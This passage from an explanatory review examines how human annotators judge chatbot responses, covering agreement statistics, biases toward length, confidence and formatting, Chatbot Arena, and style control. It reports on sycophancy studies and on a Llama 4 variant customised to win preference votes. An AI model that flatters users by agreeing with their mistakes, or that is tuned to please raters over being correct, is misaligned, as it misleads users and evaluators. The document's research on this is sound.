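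*HelpSteer2* has a similar pattern. In the first round of scoring, weighted kappa was 0.472 for correctness, 0.342 for verbosity, 0.293 for complexity and 0.169 for coherence. Coherence probably had the lowest agreement because of a ceiling effect, since its average score in the finished dataset was 3.64 out of 4.

The correctness score also covered more than factual accuracy. *HelpSteer* (2023), whose guidelines NVIDIA used as the basis for its later guidelines, defines a correct response as one that contains no mistakes and covers everything the user asked for. In the finished *HelpSteer2* data, correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. Annotators who agreed on correctness may therefore have been agreeing about which responses were good, not specifically about which were true.

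The clearest evidence against the assumption comes from *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on multimodal chatbots. Annotators scored conversations containing text and pictures from 0 to 3 on nine dimensions. Some scores applied to one turn and others to the whole conversation. For three dimensions, the team also measured agreement when annotators wrote down reasons, criticisms and suggested improvements.

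| Dimension | Applies to | Raw agreement | With written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text quality | One turn | 86.3% | – |
| Coherence with earlier turns | One turn | 85.9% | – |
| Visual quality | One turn | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| Recognition of crucial steps | Conversation | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Consistency of visual style | Conversation | 83.2% | – |
| Match between text and images | One turn | 82.8% | 87.2% |
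| Awareness of context | Conversation | 82.1% | – |
| Helpfulness and completeness | Conversation | 81.4% | – |
| Match between text and images | Conversation | 80.6% | – |

Of the nine dimensions, the match between text and images is the closest to correctness, yet annotators agreed on it least when rating whole conversations. They agreed most on text quality, which covers grammar, clarity and structure. The gaps are small, and the percentages are not corrected for chance. If nearly every text earned a 3, agreement on text quality would be high by chance alone. The rubric also requires a 3 for visual style when only one turn has an image, so annotators agree in those cases without judging the style.

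Agreement seems to depend more on whether a dimension has a definite standard than on whether it concerns facts or style. In *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants for cars, annotators agreed well on whether the assistant used honorifics correctly, which is a matter of style but follows rules. They agreed less on conciseness, where annotators can set different limits, and on whether the assistant handled a clarification properly.

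Two people can easily agree that a recipe leaves out the quantities, even if neither can cook. But they may disagree about whether a photo shows menemen or shakshuka, although that question has a correct answer.

### Agreeing about errors and finding them

Annotators can largely agree that most responses are fine and still find different errors. For the 100 English conversations in *MEDAL*, the published raw agreement and alpha are enough to calculate how many both annotators flagged.

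| Fault | Both flagged it | Only one flagged it | Neither flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 10 | 6 | 84 |
| Unsafe content | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Lack of common sense | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| Repetition | 9 | 24 | 67 |

The annotators gave the same answer about common sense in 97 conversations, but in 95 of them neither saw a problem. Of the five conversations that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged two. Agreement was better on false claims, where both flagged 10 of the 16 conversations that at least one had flagged.

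These counts also allow a rough estimate of how many conversations with false claims both annotators missed. Suppose each annotator flagged 13 conversations for false claims and every flag was right. Each then found 10 of the 13 that the other found, or 77%. If they searched independently, the total is about 13 × 13 / 10, or 17. Together they found 16, so they missed about one.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It fails if some animals never enter a trap, as it does here if both annotators lack the same knowledge. If neither has heard of menemen, both will accept the shakshuka recipe, and their shared mistake will count as agreement.

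### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, sorts the causes into three groups: the material, such as an ambiguous sentence; the task, such as unclear instructions; and the annotators, including their tastes, backgrounds and mistakes. Some of the disagreement is random, but the rest is systematic, so the same people would probably disagree in the same way if they judged the item again.

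Zhang and colleagues looked for these causes in actual disagreements. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Random misclicks are unlikely to explain so many strong, opposite preferences.

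The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. One pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes were disagreements about whether the chatbot should have refused and about which of two refusals was better. The percentages are rough because the researchers were guessing at the annotators' reasons. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

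Training can help most with errors, since annotators who learn to check each claim, and have time to do so, will miss fewer of them. Even then, two people may notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. An unclear prompt needs a different remedy. If a user writes "make it better" under a recipe, one annotator may expect a tastier dish and another a more clearly written recipe. A reviewer can add the missing context before anyone scores the responses, but this makes the benchmark's prompts less vague than real requests.

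Training can also make annotators agree about length and format, but only by giving them a rule. If the rubric tells them to prefer the shorter of two correct recipes, agreement will rise even though their tastes have not changed and many users may still want the longer recipe. The score then measures how well a chatbot follows the developer's rule, which may be what the developer wants but is no longer evidence of what people prefer.

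The company that supplies the annotators may also influence how they judge. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor's annotators, who handled general, scientific and coding prompts, often called one response clearly better, while another vendor's annotators, who handled the prompts in other languages, more often chose "slightly better". The team suspects the first vendor may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Easier prompts could also explain the difference.

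### Experts and crowd workers

Lack of expertise is one cause of disagreement, but hiring experts does not guarantee high agreement. The professionals in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison and still often disagreed. Better annotators could even agree less often. For example, two experienced accountants may notice different faults in the same spreadsheet, while two untrained people would notice neither and agree that it looks fine.

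*HelpSteer3-Preference* allows a partial comparison between specialist and generalist annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the scientific prompts and work experience in software for the coding prompts, while the requirements for general prompts were lower. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for scientific prompts, 0.897 for coding and 0.896 for general prompts. The specialists may have needed their knowledge just to agree as often as the generalists did, because their prompts were harder. The team's filtering also pushed all three figures close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference.

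A fairer test would give both groups the same responses, including some with known errors. Agreement within each group would show how consistent it is, and the known errors would show which group finds more mistakes. Specialists cost more, so a developer might reserve them for judging correctness and let a broader group judge whether a recipe is easy to follow. Crowd workers can also be hard to train for detailed work. *MEDAL*, which hired professionals, notes that an earlier study of similar faults had low pass rates when it trained people from crowdsourcing sites.

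### What quality control does to the figure

NVIDIA's team measured agreement for *HelpSteer2* at three stages, which makes its quality control unusually easy to follow. All the figures are weighted kappas.

| Stage | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Complexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.342 | 0.293 | 0.169 |
| After improvements | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.536 | 0.416 | 0.387 |
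| After dropping disputed items | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.548 | 0.427 | 0.428 |

The largest rise came between the first two stages, when the team made several changes. It clarified how to apply the guidelines to difficult cases, including whether coherence ratings should reflect earlier turns. Reviewers checked every annotation at least twice. If three annotators' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, the team brought in two more annotators and kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most. It also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others.

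Clearer guidelines can make annotators agree more, but the last two steps raise kappa even if nobody's judgement improves. The published figures do not show how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from the clearer guidelines. A developer could separate these effects by having annotators score new responses after training and calculating agreement before removing anything.

Keeping the closest three of five scores can also remove the only correct one. Suppose three annotators rate the shakshuka recipe for helpfulness. Two have never seen menemen and give it a 5, while the third recognises the dish and gives it a 2. Because the scores differ by three points, the team adds two more annotators, who don't know the dish either and give it a 5 and a 4. The team then keeps the three 5s, which agree perfectly but are wrong. Kuaishou's outside panel might have sided with the annotator who knew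 the dish.

In the last stage, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. No annotator changed a score, but the filter improved agreement, mainly on helpfulness, the dimension used to choose which samples to drop. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which closely follows helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 each for complexity and verbosity.

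This effect can be strong even when the scores are random. If two annotators ignore the responses and choose scores from 1 to 5 at random, each score equally often, their weighted kappa is 0. If every item on which they differ by more than two points is then dropped, 19 of the 25 possible combinations of scores remain, with an average squared difference of 32/19, or 1.68. Two scores drawn independently from those that remain would have an average squared difference of 3.37, twice as much. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore rises to 0.50.

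The effect is stronger with the scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and has no zero. The team kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and excluded the pair if they still differed by more than two points. Three annotators choosing at random would reach a kappa of about 0.83 on the remaining pairs. The published kappa, after filtering, is 0.890.

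This does not mean that NVIDIA's annotators were guessing. Random choices by three annotators would have passed the filter on only 28% of pairs, and the company screened its annotators and checked their work. But a kappa of 0.890 after such a filter is much weaker evidence of careful judgement than the same kappa without one. Readers also need the share of items dropped and the kappa before filtering. The filtered labels may still be useful for training a reward model, which was the dataset's purpose. In a benchmark, however, dropping disputed prompts also removes comparisons between responses of similar quality, as it did in *Omni-Reward*.

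Zhang and colleagues' kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 gives some idea of how much disagreement the filtering removes. The comparison with 0.791 is inexact because 0.389 measures agreement about the difference between two responses, while 0.791 measures agreement about the score of one. Errors in either score affect the difference, so its kappa would probably be lower even on identical data.

Attention checks, like the trivial questions in *PlaylistEval*, remove annotators who click without reading. If their answers are close to random, removing them raises agreement and improves the data. But the checks don't catch careful annotators who lack the relevant knowledge, such as those who have never heard of menemen.

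Agreement also seems to improve when annotators give written feedback. In *INTERMT*, it rose by 4.6 points for crucial steps, 4.4 for the match between text and images and 1.7 for visual quality. *INTERMT* describes the improvement as 5 to 10 points, which is more than its table supports. Having to explain a score may make annotators look more closely, but writing takes time they could spend on more items.

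*INTERMT* let annotators withdraw questions they could not grade, including those that were highly subjective or beyond their knowledge. Quality controllers sent annotations with low consistency back to be redone. One version of the paper says the research team audited 20% of the data, while the NeurIPS version says outside experts and the authors checked 5% to 10%. These steps probably removed many mistakes, but they also mean that the agreement of 80% to 86% may not carry over to a benchmark whose annotators have to score every item, and only once.

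A majority vote can hide how much individual annotators disagreed. If two-thirds of people prefer one of two responses, a panel of three will choose it about 75% of the time, and the published label will then be the same as if 99% had preferred it. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels often learned to favour one response strongly even where annotators had been split.

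Adjudication leaves one final label and no disagreement to measure, so a developer should calculate agreement from the original, independent judgements and report how many labels the adjudicator changed. If the adjudicator often sides with the minority, the majority vote was unreliable, even if agreement was high.

### Judging the same responses again

Some disagreement arises because individual annotators judge inconsistently. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators scored a set of questions that included five repeats.

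The scores were 0, 0.5 or 1. On average, annotators gave the same score both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Five questions are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer can run a similar check with little effort by repeating a few items some days later and seeing who contradicts their own earlier scores. If annotators often do, clearer score descriptions or shorter shifts may help. If they repeat their own scores but still disagree with one another, the cause is more likely to be differences in taste or knowledge.

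A ranking of models can be more stable than the individual judgements behind it. Riley and colleagues measured this stability by simulating repeated studies. A developer can try a small version without collecting new data by randomly splitting the annotators into two groups, ranking the models separately with each group's scores, and repeating the split many times. If Ming-Lite-Omni came first in about half of the rankings and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the other half, a lead of 0.022 points would be no reason to prefer either model. Stable rankings would be better evidence, but only of how similar annotators would rank the models, since both groups would share any gaps in their knowledge of Turkish breakfasts.

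## Controlled experiments: what biases annotators

Agreement figures can't reveal a bias that all the annotators share, such as trusting any confidently worded recipe. Researchers can detect such a bias with an experiment if they manage to change only one feature of a response or one condition of the task.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues ran two linked experiments. The first is the one mentioned earlier, in which one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality. It covered ten types of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of 2023 wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. The team fitted a formula to the overall scores, which ran from 1 to 5:

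overall score ≈ b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀).

Each e is 1 if the text has that type of error and 0 if not, and each w is the number of points the error takes off the score. The team used Lasso regression, which sets weak weights to exactly zero. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request both had much smaller weights than refusals. Four error types got a weight of zero, but they were also the rarest, so this doesn't mean that annotators would tolerate harmful or ungrammatical text.

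The second experiment suggests that factual errors had a small weight because annotators didn't notice them, rather than because they didn't mind them. Five models answered similar requests under instructions that the annotators could not see. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, another for an authoritative, persuasive one, and two more for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 responses, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 themselves. The table gives the share of responses with factual errors, excluding refusals.

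| Instruction to the model | Marked by the crowd | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious responses, but only about an eleventh as often in assertive ones. They could have looked the facts up, since their instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors they marked.

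The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers' percentages match 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so a few different verdicts would change them noticeably. The researchers could also see the tone of each response, which may have influenced their checking. They combined the crowd's marks by majority vote, so the crowd's figure leaves out any error that only one of four annotators caught.

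The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Under the cautious instruction, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one cautious model explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but some of that correlation probably reflects answers like this one, which deserved a low score whatever their tone.

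The first experiment also tested directly for a halo effect by showing annotators some texts under a request they had not been written for. Annotators rated these texts below the genuine answers more than 97% of the time, as they should have. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request.

Two studies from 2026 found a related mismatch without varying tone. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) showed people two answers from systems that look up documents before responding, one objectively better. Participants did not always trust the better answer more. Citing sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of displaying a model's reasoning. People preferred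 formats that laid out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they verified the reasoning better when it was shown as plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check.

### Length against accuracy

The shakshuka recipe in the opening example was longer than the menemen recipe, and wrong. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested this trade-off on a larger scale. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress.

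The study used 377 crowdworkers, who made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, who judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
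| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| About three major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Correct facts but faulty grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Based on the crowd's ratings, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. Based on the experts' ratings, it would win 31% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points among the crowd and 133 among the experts, while major errors lowered it by 66 and 270. Both groups liked longer answers about equally, but the experts either cared far more about errors or noticed more of them. The experts' ratings are less precise because their 200 comparisons were spread over 66 pairings of answer types, about three per pairing.

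*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, suggests that length also influences experts judging much better writing. Practising lawyers compared legal documents by Claude Opus 4.6, which had been told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a preference for quality would have looked almost the same as a preference for length.

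Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths by keeping each excellent document and having the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, the new version would have about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the new versions in place of the weaker documents. The excellent document's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

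The team estimated the role of length with a simple model, in which Q is the advantage from everything except length and L is the advantage from being longer:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L.

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. Q is then 7.0 points, so the excellent documents would win about 57% of comparisons at equal length. By this estimate, length accounts for about two-thirds of their original advantage. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the share that length does not explain.

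The model assumes that lengthening the weaker document changed nothing else that mattered. Yang and colleagues warn that this may be false, because extra pages of legal analysis can contain useful points. Their experiment shows that length, and whatever comes with it, strongly affects lawyers' choices, but not that the lawyers were wrong to consider it.

The effect of length can look much smaller in ordinary data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. The experiments deliberately set length against quality, so the two results are compatible.

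### Formatting and order

The evidence on formatting is weaker because much of it is observational. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes on a French public site and found that a one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise equal chatbots, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The analysis adjusted for which model wrote the response and for other formatting, but a model may use more bold text when its response contains more information.

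A proper test would show people the same sentences with and without bold text and lists. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which a response that had lost a comparison won after only its formatting changed. But GPT-4 was the judge, so the examples don't show how people would choose.

Presentation order seems to affect people's judgments less than response length does. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of chatbots in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and on average more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same. Some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, so order explains at most the remaining few per cent.

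*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in how often annotators preferred the first and second responses. Even this may overstate the bias, because the second response may have come from stronger models more often. Wu and Aji's results are hard to interpret because they describe the crowd as almost unbiased by order in their introduction, but report a distinct preference for the first answer in their analysis. Their experts leaned towards the second.

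### Agreeing with the user

Suppose the user with the photo of menemen had written, "I think this is shakshuka. How do I make it?" A chatbot that goes along with the mistake is sycophantic, meaning it seeks approval by telling people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people reward sycophancy.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which response annotators had preferred. Any single feature changed by at most about 6 percentage points the probability that annotators preferred a response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

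Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers 266 misconceptions. For each, five people chose between a sycophantic response, which agreed with the mistake, and one that corrected it and explained why. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The experiment measured persuasion more than flattery, since the crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's mistake. The team also made the test deliberately difficult by giving the crowdworkers no internet access and picking each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

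Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came closer to testing flattery. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in a friendly or machine-like tone. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o. In both experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The friendly tone modestly affected trust but didn't account for the effect of agreement.

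The live experiment, however, compared a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified with one instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in ratings could come from dislike of a harsh reply. The later version of the paper, which Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

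### When the preference is justified

Length, confidence and agreement are often real merits. A longer recipe can include the timings a cook needs, a clear instruction is easier to follow than a hesitant one, and a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. An experiment on bias therefore has to show that annotators reward such a feature even when it brings no benefit.

Wu and Aji did this for length by making some of the longer answers wrong. The crowd may reasonably prefer a long correct answer to a short correct one, because the long one contains more information, but its preference for a long answer with major errors over a short correct one is much harder to defend. Yang and colleagues could not draw the same conclusion, because nobody checked independently whether the longer legal documents had become better.

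In their sample, Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in a larger share of assertive responses than of cautious ones, while crowd annotators marked fewer errors in the assertive responses. The difference in the researchers' own count could be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the assertive responses more.

A cleaner experiment would use four versions of the answer about the eggs, with the menemen recipe and the shakshuka recipe each written once hesitantly and once confidently. The two wordings of each recipe would make exactly the same claims. Annotators would score correctness and ease of use separately. If confident wording raised only the score for ease of use, the preference for it could be justified. If it also raised the correctness score of the shakshuka recipe, annotators would be mistaking a confident tone for correctness.

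Whether a preference for agreeable responses is a bias depends on whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade the claims and responses in three human preference datasets. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The "invalid moral claims" in the table include claims about relationships.

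| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement looks reasonable, since it was stronger when the user was right. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement even more on invalid moral claims, where it was least deserved. Annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. These comparisons use existing responses rather than experiments, and the datasets differ in prompts, annotators and instructions. They are still a good reason not to treat every preference for agreement as a bias or assume that one group's bias applies to another.

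### Pictures, fatigue and pay

Hosking, Wu and Aji, Sharma, Cheng, Yang and their colleagues all tested only text, so their results don't show whether annotators check a description against a photo or video. Annotators may catch more errors when they can see the photo or video, or they may glance at it once and then judge the prose.

A developer could test whether annotators use the picture by changing it and leaving the text alone. Half the annotators would see a shakshuka recipe under a photo of shakshuka, and the other half would see the same recipe under a photo of menemen. If both groups gave the recipe the same correctness score, they would either not be using the photo or be unable to tell the dishes apart. Giving only some annotators a short note on how the dishes differ would separate these explanations. For video, the developer could swap two events in the clip and see whether annotators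 notice that the description now has them in the wrong order.

These teams also did not vary pay or shift length. Hosking and colleagues paid a median of over £13 an hour and allowed up to 200 tasks per person. Wu and Aji limited crowdworkers to 20 comparisons each and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting each answer. Both teams still found that crowdworkers missed many errors, so decent pay and short assignments don't guarantee careful checking. To measure the effects of pay or shift length, a developer would have to assign them at random and place responses with known errors at different points in the shift.

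### Testing the countermeasures

If the 5.1% difference in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were entirely due to position, a model that always appeared in the favoured place would gain about 2.5 percentage points in win rate. Putting the responses in random order is easy, adds no work, and removes this advantage on average. Showing every pair in both orders removes it more exactly but doubles the work.

Hiding the models' names is just as easy, and Wu and Aji did so, but they had no comparison group that could see the names, so their experiment didn't measure how much blinding helped. Blinding also can't remove the biases described above, because annotators can see that a response is long or confident without knowing which model wrote it.

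Equalizing length has a larger measured effect. In Yang and colleagues' model, it would reduce the excellent documents' win rate from 70.3% to about 57%. A developer can ask every chatbot for about 150 words, but then the benchmark no longer tests whether a chatbot chooses a suitable length, which matters to users. Some public leaderboards instead keep the natural responses and adjust for style statistically.

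Asking annotators to look for errors before giving an overall score also changes the results. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from annotators who had marked errors and from a separate group who had not.

| Source of the text | Overall score only | After checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
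| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Falcon narrowly led MPT without the check but trailed by 0.11 with it. This fits the annotators' finding that Falcon went off topic or misrepresented the request more than twice as often as MPT. But they marked slightly fewer factual errors in Falcon's texts than in MPT's, so the check did not simply favor the more truthful model. With 180 texts per source, changes this small could also be due to chance.

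Nearly all error types correlated more strongly with the overall score when the same annotator had checked for errors first. This may be partly an artefact, because if an annotator wrongly marks an error and then lowers the score for it, the two judgements will match better without either being more accurate. Checking first makes annotators give more weight to the errors they find, but it can't help with errors they miss.

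Scoring accuracy separately has the same limitation. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, the crowd gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors a nearly identical 955. Experts distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better, but they still missed some errors.

A detailed checklist can also make judgements less sensitive to quality. Yang and colleagues had lawyers score some documents against expert-written criteria and compare others directly. Direct comparisons favoured the better document 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for checklist scores, counting ties as half. Scoring with the checklist also took more than twice as long. Because the better document was nearly always longer, the checklist may have reduced the preference for length, or it may have failed to capture real differences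 in quality.

A developer can test any of these measures on its own annotators by planting known errors in confident and hesitant responses and counting how many they catch. If the annotators catch 80% of the errors in the hesitant responses and 30% in the confident ones, they need better ways to check facts, such as a verified name for the dish in each photo, more than another reminder to ignore the tone.

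## Large public comparisons: open voting and stratified samples

An in-house benchmark usually relies on a small group of annotators, who may have little in common with the chatbot's users. Two much larger projects gather judgements from tens of thousands of people. Chatbot Arena lets anyone on the internet vote, while HUMAINE recruits paid participants by age, ethnicity and politics.

### Anonymous voting

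Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous chatbots side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that their public voting site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. They chose pairwise comparison because they saw no way to make so many strangers follow one rubric. The site calculates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model and ranks a model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. To save votes, it more often shows pairs of models whose results are still uncertain. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate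 win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800.

The prompts are new and come from people who want an answer, which is hard to achieve with a fixed set of questions. But nobody selects the voters, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most people voted after one response from each model.

Arena also has an image version, in which people vote on responses to questions about pictures. Someone who uploads a photo of menemen and asks what it is probably doesn't know, so they may well vote for a response that mistakes it for shakshuka and gives a recipe for that.

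### The crowd against experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge 160 of the site's comparisons, called battles, without seeing the models' names. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and looked up facts. Every battle included GPT-4-Turbo. The last column below is calculated from how often each judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo, assuming that ties were rare.

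| Opponent | Judges | Raw agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The team concluded that the votes were of decent quality. However, GPT-4-Turbo won most battles, so two judges could often agree just by favouring it most of the time. The crowd and the first expert agreed about Llama no more often than they would have by chance. The team blamed most of the gap between the crowd and the experts on voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

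The crowd still picked the right model overall, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 81% of battles, compared with 89% and 87% for the experts. Random voting mistakes would only make the gap between the models look smaller, but a shared taste for one model's style could change the ranking.

Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in the question, reported in a blog post that its staff disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. That is much worse than the Berkeley figures and about what coin tosses would produce if there were no ties. The two samples used different models and judges, so they don't give a general error rate for Arena.

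### Adjusting for style

Arena's operators can't make every chatbot write 150 words, but they can estimate how much length and formatting affect the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The probability that model A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄))).

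As before, a and b are the models' strengths. Each z is the difference between the two responses on one feature, and the regression estimates the weights w together with the strengths. For length,

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The division makes 20 extra words count for more in a short response than in a long one. The team then puts the features on a common scale to compare their weights.

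Suppose the shakshuka recipe has 400 words, the menemen recipe has 50, and the weight on length is 0.5, with no further scaling. Then z₁ is 350/450, or 0.78, and length adds 0.39 to the exponent. If the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same, the longer recipe has about a 60% chance of winning. This method, called style control, attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model.

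In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Of the four features, length had by far the largest effect.

The adjustment can remove too much, because the regression can't separate useful detail from a taste for long answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomized trials, like the experiments on length described earlier.

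Style control can also remove too little, because it covers only the features somebody has thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Neither version corrects for a confident tone or for agreement with a mistaken user. Style control also doesn't correct for factual errors that voters miss, such as confusing menemen with shakshuka.

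### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, and a version of its Maverick model that differed from the downloadable one took second place on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled this version "Experimental" but, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, did not mention that the result didn't apply to the public model. Heise also noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

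The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they described the model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer. They also promised to update their policies. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's responses were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis, and that it fell from second place to fifth under style control.

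The operators then tested the public version, and AINews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style control had therefore corrected for only part of the difference between the two versions. The rest may have come from features it didn't measure, such as tone, or from real differences in response quality.

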